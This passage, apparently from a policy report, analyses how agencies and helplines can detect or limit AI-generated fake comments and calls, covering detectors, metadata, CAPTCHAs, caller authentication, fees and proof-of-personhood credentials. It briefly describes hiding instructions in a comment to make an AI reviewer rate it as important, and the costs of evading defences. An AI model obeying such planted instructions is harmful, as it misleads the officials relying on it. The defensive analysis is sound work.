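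An algorithm called k-means can then sort the comments into groups. It starts with a few provisional centres, assigns each comment to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its comments, and repeats until the groups stop changing. The analyst chooses the number of groups beforehand, and could get two groups even if the comments contain nine different arguments.

Grouping comments by their embeddings would probably bring together most of the 40,000 invented dry cleaners who complain about the cost of the solvent limit. But suppose a real dry cleaner makes the same complaint and adds one sentence pointing out that the agency's test gives false readings in humid weather. The embedding mostly reflects the common complaint, so the comment lands in the middle of the group, and an official who reads ten examples from the group will almost certainly miss the useful sentence about the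 test.

Splitting comments into smaller pieces reduces this danger. The US health department's *Analyzing Public Comments on Proposed Rule* describes how the department used AI to tag separate segments of each comment on a rule for Head Start, the federal preschool programme, and to draft summaries by topic. The contractor RTI instead offers a tool that picks out the most critical comments for staff to read first. RTI reports that it has supported reviews of Medicare's physician payment rules over five rulemaking cycles, but this is RTI's account of its own product and doesn't show how many important comments the tool misses.

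Grouping submissions doesn't show whether the senders exist. The wildlife charity's 80,000 real members all signed the same letter, so they would form a much tighter group than the invented dry cleaners.

### What a detector's flag means

AI-text detectors estimate from a text's wording whether a language model wrote it. The best now make few mistakes on ordinary prose. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared four detectors and found that Pangram's false positive and false negative rates were close to zero, even on passages of 50 words or fewer and on text that a "humaniser" program had reworded to escape detection. Shah and Levy's court sample suggests the same.

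Older detectors often missed machine-written text that had been paraphrased and often flagged human writing by non-native English speakers, and a docket is likely to contain both. Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text*, ran machine-written text through a paraphrasing model, and the share that one detector caught fell from 70.3% to 4.6%. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues gave seven detectors 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for an English test. On average, the detectors labelled 61% of them as machine-written, but they rarely mislabelled essays by American schoolchildren. Many of these detectors treated predictable wording as a sign of machine writing, and people writing in a second language tend to use common words and simple sentences.

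Those programs are out of date, but an agency could still buy a poor detector, and that would harm immigrants commenting on a visa rule. Even a good detector's flags need careful interpretation. Suppose that 1,000 of an agency's 20,000 comments come from machine personas, and that its detector catches 95% of AI text and wrongly flags 1% of human text. It would flag 950 of the machine comments and 190 of the 19,000 genuine ones, so one flag in six would be wrong.

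The proportion depends heavily on who is commenting and how. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Situation | Comments flagged | Flagged comments from real people |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 machine personas, as above | 1,140 | 190 (17%) |
| Only 100 machine personas | 294 | 199 (68%) |
| Paraphrasing cuts the share caught to 40% | 590 | 190 (32%) |
| 2,000 of the real people write in a second language, and the detector wrongly flags 10% of them | 1,320 | 370 (28%) |
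| 1,900 of the real people had a chatbot write for them | 2,926 | 1,976 (68%) |

When machine personas are rare, most of a detector's flags are false alarms, so its flags are least reliable in a docket that nobody has attacked. In the fourth row, people writing in a second language make up about a tenth of the genuine commenters but account for more than half of the false alarms.

The last row matters most because 1,805 of its 1,976 flags on real people are correct. These people did use AI, so a more accurate detector would still flag them. Passing fake submissions is just as serious an error. If a person wrote the five templates behind the 12,000 letters about retirement savings, a perfect AI-text detector would pass every letter, including those sent in the names of dead people.

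Using flags to delete comments would therefore silence real people and leave forgeries made without AI in place. The Administrative Conference of the United States recommended in 2021 that agencies label comments they have identified as computer-generated, or store them separately, and record in the docket that they have done so. This is a safer use of an imperfect test because anyone can still find the comment, though a mistaken public label can be unfair to the person who wrote it.

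Detecting synthetic voices is harder. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on fakes that had circulated online. Open-source programs scored 48% lower than on earlier benchmarks on a standard measure of how well they separate real audio from fake. Commercial programs did better, but not as well as forensic analysts.

The base-rate problem is also extreme for emergency lines. US centres receive roughly 600,000 calls a day, so a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of them would flag about 6,000 real callers daily. It would also flag people who call using a speech device, because their voices are synthetic even though the callers are real. A flag therefore can't justify hanging up, though it might justify asking a supervisor to listen in.

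### Delivery records and named senders

Metadata, the record of how and when a message arrived, can reveal patterns that its wording does not show. *Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments* reports that on nine occasions in 2017, more than 75,000 net neutrality comments entered the docket in the same second. Those comments were plainly submitted in bulk. But an honest campaign that collects signatures for a month and uploads them together leaves the same pattern. Regulations.gov, the website most federal agencies use for comments, has a direct connection for such uploads.

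Timing therefore shows how the comments were delivered and sometimes who delivered them. An agency that knows the uploader can ask for the records of consent, so metadata is most useful for deciding where to look next. Timing is also easier to disguise than a template. Weiss's program paused at random, so its comments did not arrive in a detectable burst.

Writing to the people named is the only one of these methods that tests identity directly. It works poorly if few of them answer, as the South Coast air district found. An agency can learn more from the same effort by choosing whom to contact. If staff telephoned 150 people whose comments a detector had flagged as AI-written and 150 whose comments it had not, they would find out whether false names were concentrated in the flagged comments or spread through the whole docket.

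Agency staff could also concentrate on checking comments that might change the rule. If the agency intends to rely on someone's claim to have worked with the solvent for 30 years, that claim is worth a phone call, but a one-line objection isn't. Staff might then need to check 30 people instead of 20,000.

People whose names have been misused also need a way to contact the agency. The Administrative Conference advised agencies to let them report a false comment, even after the deadline, and ask to have the comment or their name removed. Sarah Reeves had no such option when she found her dead mother's name in the FCC's docket.

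### Answering arguments instead of counting people

None of these tools can remove every AI-generated persona from a docket, so an agency can rely instead on its duty to answer arguments, regardless of how many people make them. If a comment from a fake dry cleaner correctly identifies a flaw in the agency's measurements, the agency should fix the flaw.

Much of the Administrative Conference's 2021 advice fits this approach. It suggested that agencies could post one example of a set of identical comments if they still counted the rest in the reported total, and that organisers could file a single comment with many signatures. If an agency relied on a comment it knew was falsely attributed, it should put an anonymous version in the docket, which preserves the argument without the false signature. The Conference's recommendations are not binding on agencies.

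An agency that answers arguments still has to find them. Randolph May, a senior fellow of the Conference who had commented in every net neutrality proceeding for 15 years, wrote in a separate statement that the 2017 flood often made it nearly impossible to search the docket for useful evidence. Answering arguments therefore protects an agency better from an opinion attack than from a capacity attack. It also doesn't deal with invented patients or neighbours who claim first-hand knowledge.

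According to Revesz, the White House office then worked with the General Services Administration, which runs Regulations.gov, to give agencies better deduplication tools and add checks when comments are submitted. It also set up an informal group where dozens of officials from different agencies exchanged advice on problems such as false names. None of these measures required agencies to check who had written a comment.

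The Administrative Conference returned to the subject in April 2026, when it advertised for consultants to study how agencies receive, analyse and answer comments, including with AI, according to Notice & Comment's *ACUS Update* (2026). In October it asked the public for suggestions by 28 December, according to PolicyRisk's *Gov Wants Tips on Faster App Decisions* (2026). The consultants are due to take part in a meeting of the full Conference in December 2027 or June 2028, so new recommendations are probably at least a year away.

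The House of Representatives' *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (2026), sponsored by Clay Higgins of Louisiana, would require agencies to verify "to the greatest extent possible" that a human submitted each electronic comment. Agencies would have to label mass comments and could post one example with a count of the rest. They would also have to publish a policy on computer-generated comments, and the Government Accountability Office would report on how common these were. The bill was among the papers for a House Oversight Committee meeting on 22 July 2026. It will lapse unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

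The bill's definitions would leave large gaps. A comment is "computer-generated" if software produced most of its substance, but an agency can't tell from the text whether a chatbot produced the arguments or only wrote up the sender's. A "mass comment" must be identical or "substantively identical" to others, and agencies would have to decide whether that covers 20,000 differently worded letters making the same argument. The bill also doesn't address false names. An employee who pasted 50 forged letters into the form by hand would pass its test, because a human submitted them.

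### How one form could add 999,999 comments

Until September 2026, anyone could inflate the number of comments on Regulations.gov without inventing any commenters. A user who attached a file could indicate that it contained comments from more than one person or entity, then enter any number up to 999,999, which the site added to the displayed total. In *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, Marcum and Haddad (2026) report testing this on a Bureau of Land Management docket, where the count rose from 310 to more than a million by the next day.

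The flaw had already affected news reports, which cited 500,000 comments on a proposal by the White House's budget office to change the rules for federal grants. The site displayed 496,606, but the agency had posted only 164,654. The posted figure isn't an exact count of genuine comments, since agencies withhold some and may post others submitted under false names. Even by that figure, the proposal was among the proposals with the most comments on the site.

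Marcum and Haddad then compared the number of comments received with the number posted for a random sample of 300 proposed rules, and most matched closely. One exception, a maintenance order for a single Airbus model, listed 656,575 comments received and four posted. They could not prove that someone had entered a false number, but had no other explanation. Faking mass interest in an aircraft repair has no obvious benefit, so the number may have been a mistake or a prank.

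A large gap between the number of comments received and the number posted can also have an innocent explanation. The Environmental Protection Agency posts one letter to represent thousands of identical ones. It received 121,798 comments on its rule on protected waters and posted 2,095.

GSA removed the question from the form on 4 September 2026. Six days later it relabelled the total as the number of submissions received, including unpublished ones. Marcum and Haddad established the dates by comparing archived copies of the site's code, and they don't know whether their July article prompted the change. GSA did not correct the old totals, so in October the test docket still displayed the experiment's false count of 1,037,743 comments on a working public channel.

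The question had a legitimate use, because a petition with 10,000 signatures would otherwise count as one comment. Without it, the site apparently can't include those signatures in its total, so campaigners have less reason to follow the Administrative Conference's advice to file joint comments. GSA could have kept the question and shown the number of claimed signatures separately from the number of submissions.

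Even an accurate total is hard to interpret without a baseline. Marcum and Paine (2026) counted 19.77 million published comments across 62,432 rulemaking dockets in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* The yearly average rose from about 279,000 in 2008–2015 to 1.52 million in 2016–2025, mainly because a few dockets attracted very large campaigns. Most of the second period came before ChatGPT, so the increase is not in itself evidence of AI use. Because comments are so unevenly distributed, an agency may go years before it needs any of these tools, then need all of them within a month.

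### When software reads the comments

Agencies are also giving some of the reading to AI. The council of federal chief data officers tested language-processing software for this purpose before the current models arrived (CDO Council, 2021). The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention now uses generative AI to classify each comment as supporting, opposing or neutral towards a proposed rule, and the Department of Transportation uses AI agents to sort comments by category and sentiment, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026).

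Sorting comments with software can save a great deal of time. Corcoran (2023), in *Preserving Democratic Legitimacy in the Application of A.I. to Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking*, described language software as a powerful potential answer to mass comments but warned that it brought its own risks. One is that sorting comments by sentiment produces a tally of support and opposition, which agencies are supposed to ignore. An official who sees a chart in which 90% of commenters oppose a rule may be influenced by 40,000 invented dry cleaners whose comments no one has read.

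There is also a legal risk, because an agency must be able to show a court that it reached its decision by reasoning. Former federal officials cited by SEJ warned that courts might overturn rules made with AI, and a university AI specialist added that it is generally impossible to know how current systems reach their conclusions.

Skerry (2026) writes in *Don't Believe the Hype* that an agency using AI in rulemaking might have to explain how the developers designed and adjusted the system, what instructions staff gave it, and how they checked its answers. Skerry wrote the memo for Public Citizen, a campaign group that opposes any use of AI in rulemaking. The memo also describes a lawsuit over the Education Department's apparent use of AI to review and answer comments. Another group, Student Defense, sued in October 2025 to make the department disclose how far it had used AI in rulemaking.

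The legal risk probably depends on what the agency lets the software decide. If AI indexes the comments and staff read the originals before answering them, the agency can explain its decision without explaining the model. If staff read only a summary that omits a significant comment, careful reasoning about the other comments won't make up for the omission. An agency can measure this risk by having people read a few hundred comments in full and count the significant points the software missed. The sample should include some comments with unusual arguments.

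Skerry also argues that a flood of repetitive AI comments could cause "model collapse" and make an agency's AI worse at analysing them. This seems mistaken, because model collapse happens when developers train a model on the output of other models, and a model doesn't normally train on the documents it reads. A sender could, however, hide instructions in a comment, such as a request to rate it as especially important. A badly protected system might follow instructions that a human reader would dismiss.

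### When officials do care about numbers

Advice to ignore totals suits an agency that has to defend its rule in court. But members of elected boards need to know what voters want and may lose their seats if they guess wrong, so 20,000 emails against a ban on gas heaters can seem highly relevant to them.

The law professor Nina Mendelson makes a related argument about federal agencies in a statement published with the Administrative Conference's recommendations. She argues that many rules involve value judgements and that the statute invites "views" as well as data. In the early 2000s, the US Coast Guard planned areas for live weapons practice on the Great Lakes. It considered the plan justified and low in risk, but later abandoned it. Mendelson thinks that seriously seeking comments would have revealed the public's resistance. She accepts that rulemaking is not a vote, but considers a large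 number of comments a "yellow flag" that should lead an agency to investigate.

This is a good argument for noticing how many emails arrive, but not for treating the number as a measure of public opinion. Even if every email is genuine, they come from people a campaign reached, so they can't show what other residents think. To find out, a board could survey a few hundred residents chosen at random. A forger who sent 20,000 emails could then, at most, make the board pay for a survey and wait for the results.

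A survey gives a resident who has barely heard of the rule the same weight as one who is furious about it, but politicians care about the difference because the furious one is more likely to vote based on the issue. Board members can check how strongly people feel by talking to those who wrote, which may also expose false messages, as it did for Gary Simrill and the two North Carolina commissioners. Before citing constituents' emails as a reason for a vote, a member could pick 30 at random and call the people named in them. If half of the emails used real people's names without their consent and ten of the 30 people answered, the chance that all ten had agreed to write would be about one in a thousand.

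## How well limits on entry and proof of personhood work

A board member who calls 30 of the people named on a batch of emails may expose forgeries, but only after the batch has arrived. An institution can also try to keep false messages out by making every message harder or more expensive to send, though real users then face the same obstacle.

### CAPTCHA tests

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle, such as picking out the traffic lights in a grid of photographs, meant to tell people from software. Some versions show a box marked "I'm not a robot" and add a puzzle only when the evidence, including how the visitor's browser behaves, is inconclusive. In *アメリカの規則制定手続における大量コメント問題*, an article on mass comments in US rulemaking, Masaki (2025) recounts that Senate staff found no federal comment system using a CAPTCHA in 2019. Regulations.gov later added one.

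Software can now pass many of these tests. Schmitz and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer, whose image-recognition program solved all the picture puzzles of one widely used type. Long before that, attackers could cheaply hire people to pass the tests. *Clear Human Web* (2026) cites a 2010 study of firms that paid people to solve CAPTCHAs and charged customers about a dollar per thousand, a price at which getting 20,000 comments past the test costs about $20.

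The tests also take up real users' time. When Searles and colleagues timed 1,400 people in 2023, distorted-text puzzles took 9 to 15 seconds, and people often answered them wrong. Picture puzzles are worse for blind people, who need the site to offer a usable alternative. A CAPTCHA still stops simple scripts, so it may be worth having on a form that gets a lot of spam, but it won't stop anyone willing to spend $20.

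### Japan's address limits

In the winter of 2024–25, Japan's government asked for comments on its energy plan for 2040 and received 41,421. Many used the same phrases to oppose new nuclear plants. According to press reports that Masaki cites, people shared drafts, some written with AI, on social media and competed to send the most comments or to get a round receipt number.

The national comment website did little to discourage this. It let people comment without giving a name and asked for only one opinion per form, so anyone with several points had to submit several times, as the climate group Kiko Network (2025) explained to its supporters. The site did have an "I'm not a robot" CAPTCHA, which already appears in an earlier Kiko Network guide, *GX基本方針等パブコメ提出方法* (2023).

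By March 2025 senior officials were discussing whether to refuse identical messages from the same IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection, and whether to require an email address and not count repeat responses from it. Schmitz and colleagues write that the authorities did block submissions to the energy consultation by IP address. Masaki describes such blocking only as an option, and reports that in May the communications ministry chose milder measures, replacing consecutive receipt numbers with random ones and telling ministries they could publish rounded totals. How far Japan went with blocking is therefore unclear, and neither Masaki nor Schmitz and colleagues report how many comments it stopped.

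The economy ministry's own count suggests that a limit of one comment per person could not have stopped many comments. *Massive pubic comment submission with generated AI* (nishio, 2025) summarises a newspaper report that 46 people had sent ten or more comments each, 3,940 in total, including 457 from one person. A perfectly enforced limit would have removed 3,894 of these, or 9% of all comments submitted, plus any extra comments from people who sent between two and nine. The ministry may have missed people who switched addresses between comments, but on these figures most of the flood came from a large number of people who each sent a few.

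IP addresses are a poor way to count people. Everyone in an office or a student residence may share one, so a limit per address could shut out colleagues who happen to agree. A determined sender can also switch between addresses. When a federal website cut off Max Weiss's university address, his program continued through addresses in Seattle and Frankfurt. Attackers can also rent residential proxies, which pass traffic through devices in other people's homes and make one sender look like thousands of households. In July 2026 Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications asked for comments on how to counter such proxies (*意見公募要領*, 2026). A rule against identical messages is also easy to evade, because a chatbot can reword each one.

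The anti-nuclear group CNIC objected to limits of any kind. Its statement *Government’s alarming revision of the public comment system* (2025) points out that the website accepts at most 6,000 characters at a time, so someone responding to a plan hundreds of pages long may need several submissions. CNIC had campaigned against the energy plan and stood to lose from a limit, but it is right on this point, and a limit of one comment per person would need a higher character limit.

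Surges continued after the May measures. In October, The Japan Times (2025) reported that comments on letting married couples keep separate surnames had risen more than thirtyfold since the previous consultation, and that over 90% were negative. Members of the government's expert panel noticed awkward, repeated phrases. Random receipt numbers may have stopped people from competing for round numbers, but they give people who care about the issue no reason to submit fewer comments.

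### Phone numbers and caller authentication

A helpline can limit how many calls it takes from each number, but callers can forge their caller ID. The main defence against this in the United States is STIR/SHAKEN. The phone company where a call begins attaches a digital signature that includes one of three ratings. An A means the company knows the customer and has confirmed their right to use the number. A B means it knows the customer but hasn't confirmed the number, and a C means it knows only where the call entered its network. The company that delivers the call checks the signature. Older equipment that doesn't use internet technology can't carry these signatures, so some legitimate calls arrive without one.

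The system authenticates the number, not the speaker, so a machine persona that calls from a properly rented number can get an A. The rating is also only as reliable as the company that gives it. In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received calls that imitated President Biden's voice and displayed a local political organiser's number. Lingo Telecom had rated the calls A, and later paid $1 million to settle with the FCC.

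Authentication is still useful because it makes a limit per number harder to evade. If the tenants' helpline took three calls a day from each number, the landlord who has software ring it 300 times a day would need 100 numbers. If each rents for a dollar a month, that adds $100 to the landlord's monthly costs, which might discourage a prankster but not someone with a serious grudge. The limit would also cut off a hostel where 40 residents share one phone, and perhaps a tenant whose calls keep dropping.

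Emergency lines can use very few of these barriers. Operators can't ask someone reporting a fire to solve a puzzle, pay a fee or show a passport. In the United States, even a phone with no service plan can reach 911. Limiting calls per number would be dangerous too, because one person may call several times as a fire spreads. A poor authentication rating can help investigators trace a hoax, but it doesn't justify leaving the call unanswered.

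Emergency centres can limit calls more freely on their ten-digit administrative lines, which were the target of the attack CISA described. A centre with eight call-takers could limit administrative calls to three of them at a time. An attack on those lines would then delay alarm companies and other agencies, but five call-takers would stay free for 911. The centre could also keep a list of numbers it always lets through.

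### Australia's abandoned fees

Australia's government introduced a bill in September 2025 to change its freedom of information law, which lets anyone ask for official documents. The bill would have added application fees, banned anonymous requests and capped staff time at 40 hours per request. Attorney-General Michelle Rowland and her Labor colleagues partly blamed AI, and the government claimed to be sure that bots had generated many of the requests, according to The Nightly's *Labor’s blame of ‘AI bots, foreign actors, criminal gangs’ for FOI attack*.

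Officials could not support this claim. They admitted at a Senate hearing that they could not identify requests from AI bots, or even tell whether there were any (Johnson, 2025, *No bots about it, government can't even identify if an FoI request*). The evidence in *Key issues*, a chapter of the Parliament of Australia's committee report on the bill, is more modest. Some agencies had received requests that people wrote with AI, which were often long and hard to understand.

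The chapter also describes what looks like a real capacity attack. Requests to eSafety, the country's online safety regulator, rose by 2,288% in a year. eSafety attributed many of them to an "end eSafety" campaign meant to divert its resources, and said that people had acknowledged this aim on social media. Most of the requests came through a website set up after a lawsuit involving the regulator. This evidence shows that the volume was abnormal and strongly suggests that the aim was to divert resources, but it doesn't indicate that anyone used invented people or AI.

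A fee might well have stopped the eSafety campaign, since few people will pay $30 to annoy a regulator. But it would also have applied to other people making FOI requests. Australians made about 38,000 requests a year between 2015 and 2021, according to The Daily Aus' *The Govt has ditched plans to restrict FOI requests*. The bill exempted requests for personal information, so someone asking for their own immigration file would not have had to pay, but a local reporter asking about a toxic waste site would have.

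Experience elsewhere suggests that even small fees deter many real users. After Ireland introduced a €15 charge in 2003, its information commissioner found that requests for non-personal information fell by 75%, although the same law had also widened the exemptions. Britain began charging people to bring employment claims in 2013, and claims fell by about two thirds. When the UK Supreme Court struck the fees down in 2017, it noted that the success rate had fallen too. The rate should have risen if the fees had mainly discouraged hopeless cases. Schmitz and colleagues point out that in many countries it is illegal to charge people who apply for welfare benefits.

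The ban on anonymous requests would have done less than the fees to stop machine personas, because the bill required applicants to give a full name and software can supply one. The ban would have been more useful against real people who harass staff. An agency can ask the regulator to declare a person vexatious, but not if the abusive messages are anonymous and the agency can't show that one person sent them.

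Australia's information commissioner advises agencies to consider an online form that checks for bots. The commissioner also advises them to stay open to requests made in other ways, because the law doesn't require people to use a particular form. An attacker blocked by the form could therefore send requests by email instead.

The lower house passed the bill in November 2025 (Parliament of Australia, *Freedom of Information Amendment Bill 2025*, 2025), but the opposition, the Greens and transparency groups fought it. Finance Minister Katy Gallagher withdrew it in the Senate on 5 March 2026 (InDaily Queensland, *Labor scraps controversial freedom of information bill*, 2026). Clancy Moore of Transparency International Australia welcomed the decision but said the existing system was still slow, underfunded and too secretive (LSJ, *Government backs down on FOI law reforms*). The government had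 asked the public to accept less access because of a threat it couldn't measure, and it might have done better to present the eSafety figures as its main case.

### Identity checks

An AI agent can't attend an appointment, so requiring people to appear in person stops almost all automated submissions. It also stops people who live far from an office, can't get time off work or can't easily leave home. Few people would make the trip to comment on a proposed rule.

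Checking identity online is less of a burden. Schmitz and colleagues recommend it for the most exposed services, because software can then enforce a per-person limit. The service can also fill in details the government already holds, making the form easier for honest users. More than 100 jurisdictions have some digital identity system, though their quality varies greatly.

Masaki doubts that identity checks suit public consultations. A simple check, such as asking for a name and an email address, doesn't stop people from using someone else's name. A strict one, such as requiring Japan's My Number identity card, would discourage the broad participation that consultations are meant to attract. It would also raise the question of how to check companies, associations and foreigners, who are also allowed to comment.

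Commenters may also have good reasons to stay anonymous. CNIC gives the example of a civil servant who opposes their own ministry's policy. It also notes that in 2002 Japan's Defense Agency investigated people who had requested documents from it and circulated a list of them internally.

### How proof of personhood works

*Proof of personhood* is meant to enforce a per-person limit without identifying anyone. Computer scientists call the problem it addresses a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many. *Identity Amortization* (2026) recounts that John Douceur showed in 2002 that a system with no central authority cannot in general prevent such attacks, so someone has to check that each participant is a different person. One proposal is the "pseudonym party", where people gather in several places at the same time and each receives one token, since nobody can be in two places at once.

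Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, describe the version of proof of personhood that governments and companies now discuss most. An issuer, such as a government office, gives each person at most one credential. The person can use it to show a website that they are a real human without revealing anything else. The issuer can't see where people use their credentials, and two websites can't tell that they are dealing with the same person, even if they compare records.

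Suppose a dry cleaner named Rosa wants to comment on the solvent rule. She visits the issuer once and shows a passport, and the issuer checks that it hasn't enrolled her before. Her phone creates a long secret number, s, which never leaves the phone. The issuer signs a scrambled version of s, and this signature is her credential.

When Rosa comments, her phone combines s with the docket's own number, d, to calculate a pseudonym

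n = F(s, d)

where F is a function that always gives the same result for the same inputs but can't practically be run backwards. The phone also sends a *zero-knowledge proof*, a calculation that convinces the agency that the issuer signed the s behind n, without revealing s or the signature. The agency stores n with her comment. If Rosa comments again on the same docket, her phone produces the same n, and the agency can refuse the second comment or file it with the first. On another docket d is different, so her pseudonym is too, and nobody can link the two.

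To allow each person three comments, the agency can have the phone add a counter that runs from 1 to 3, giving everyone exactly three valid pseudonyms. According to *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026), the Privacy Pass technology already offers something similar, with anonymous tokens that websites can ration for each user.

A personhood credential shows that a comment comes from a real person who has not reached their comment limit. It doesn't verify the person's claimed occupation or stop them from signing with a neighbour's name. It would have blocked the student who submitted comments from 7.7 million invented supporters of net neutrality, but a few dozen people with valid credentials could still pose as patients with first-hand experience. An agency that wants to prevent people from commenting under someone else's name has to check names, which removes the anonymity the credential was meant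 to protect.

### The price of a borrowed person

If each credential allows only one comment, someone who wants to file 20,000 false comments needs 20,000 credentials, so the protection depends on what it costs to rent, buy or steal one. Press reports in 2023 described sellers in China offering accounts with World ID, a commercial proof-of-personhood service, for $30 or less. Apart from that price and the CAPTCHA rate, the figures in this table are assumptions.

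| How the attacker gets in | Cost per comment | Cost of 20,000 comments |
|---|---|---|
| Pays people to solve CAPTCHAs | 0.1 cents | $20 |
| Rents credentials for one docket | $5 | $100,000 |
| Buys credentials for $30 and uses each once | $30 | $600,000 |
| Buys credentials for $30 and uses each in 50 dockets | 60 cents | $12,000 |
| Posts paper letters, which need no credential | $1 | $20,000 |

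Renting credentials at $5 each would have raised the broadband industry's bill for 8.5 million comments from $4.2 million, or 49 cents a comment, to more than $42 million. That might have ended the campaign. But the actual rent could easily be lower. Most people never comment on a proposed rule, so they would be lending a credential they wouldn't have used on that docket, and might do it for a dollar or a shopping voucher.

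Reusing credentials lowers the price further, because a firm that runs campaigns all year can spread the cost of each one over many dockets. *Identity Amortization* examines this kind of effect. The privacy protection also helps the firm by preventing agencies from seeing that the same 20,000 credentials were used to comment on solvents, pensions and fishing quotas within a month. If the issuer requires regular renewal, the firm has less time to reuse each credential, but honest users have to renew theirs too.

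Requiring a credential protects an agency only up to the cost of the cheapest way around it. If the agency accepts paper letters from people who have no credential, as it probably should, no attacker will pay $5 to rent a credential when a letter costs a dollar. Paper letters still slow the attacker down, and a delivery of 20,000 is hard to overlook.

Per-person limits protect a helpline less than a docket because an attacker needs fewer credentials to overwhelm it. At the hypothetical helpline with ten staff, 12 false 15-minute calls an hour use up all the spare capacity, which comes to 96 calls over an eight-hour day. With a limit of one call per person per day, the attacker would need 96 credentials. These would cost $480 at $5 each, on top of $144 for synthesised speech. The attack would still cost less than the $960 the city would have to spend on three extra staff to replace the lost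 capacity.

### Who could issue credentials in late 2026

World ID is the best-known system in use. Its operator, Tools for Humanity, photographs people's irises with a device called the Orb and checks that each person hasn't already enrolled before giving them a credential. Sam Altman co-founded the company and also runs OpenAI, where Adler worked when the 2024 paper appeared, so some of the idea's promoters have had a commercial interest in it.

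Governments have objected to how the company behind World ID collects its data. In March 2024, Spain's data protection authority ordered it to stop scanning people's eyes. Brazil's authority banned it from paying people for scans in January 2025, saying payment could distort their consent. Kenya's High Court ordered it to delete Kenyans' biometric data in May 2025. A consultation that accepted only World ID would exclude people in countries where the company can't operate, along with anyone who refuses to have their eyes scanned.

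The European Union is building a public alternative. A 2024 regulation requires every member state to offer its people a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. The wallet is a phone app that holds official documents and can prove a single fact, such as the owner's age, without showing the rest. Its use is voluntary, and services must register before requesting data from it. The regulation also lets people use pseudonyms, but these limit submissions only if the wallet gives each person a single pseudonym for each service, since someone with several could comment under each of them.

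Neither system has a published record of protecting a comment docket or a public helpline. Estimates of how many false submissions either one would stop, or how many real people it would deter, still depend on assumptions like those in the table.

### Power, privacy and exclusion

An issuer that can grant credentials can also refuse or revoke them. If the same government runs the consultation and issues the credentials, it could silence its critics, and few of them would be able to prove it. Using several issuers reduces this danger but loosens the limit on how many comments each person can file. If five issuers don't compare records, each person could hold five credentials, and 4,000 people could file 20,000 comments. If the issuers compare records to prevent this, they create the kind of central register that people were worried about.

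The cryptography only partly protects Rosa's privacy. An agency can still record her IP address, and her comment may identify her if it mentions that she runs the only dry cleaner in a small town. Websites might also start asking for a credential they don't need because asking has become easy. The EU's registration rule partly addresses this. A frightened officer considering a tip line about police misconduct would not be reassured to hear that the cryptography is sound, because the officer would first have to trust a government app.

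Credentials would be hardest to get for people without documents, a smartphone or a fixed address, many of whom depend heavily on public services. An agency can let them comment by letter, or let a library or charity vouch for them, but each alternative gives attackers another way in. This is a bigger problem for a benefits line, where the people without credentials may be the ones who most need to get through, than for a docket, where the agency can read a few hundred uncredentialed letters with extra care.

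### When an assistant acts for someone

A proof-of-personhood credential has to belong to the person an AI agent works for, not to the agent. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) points out that anyone can copy an agent at almost no cost, so giving each agent its own credential would not limit the number of agents. The subtitle of *Clear Human Web* describes a similar arrangement, "Where a Person Vouches for Every Client".

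If a pensioner asks an assistant to file a complaint, the assistant can use the pensioner's credential, and the complaint counts towards their limit. The ombudsman doesn't need to know who chose the words. CNIC similarly argues that AI-written comments express the opinion of whoever gave the instructions. Counting complaints this way treats a good-faith surge fairly, but it doesn't limit how long each complaint is.

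Delegation also makes credentials easier to rent. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* warns that systems like World ID keep their guarantees only if people can't resell or share credentials and automated agents can't generate them. If the pensioner's assistant can use a credential while the pensioner is asleep, so can the software of a stranger who has paid for access. An issuer could require the owner to approve each submission with a fingerprint or face scan on their own phone. That would take the pensioner a few seconds, but a campaign with 20,000 rented credentials would need approval from 20,000 people, some of whom might read the submission first.
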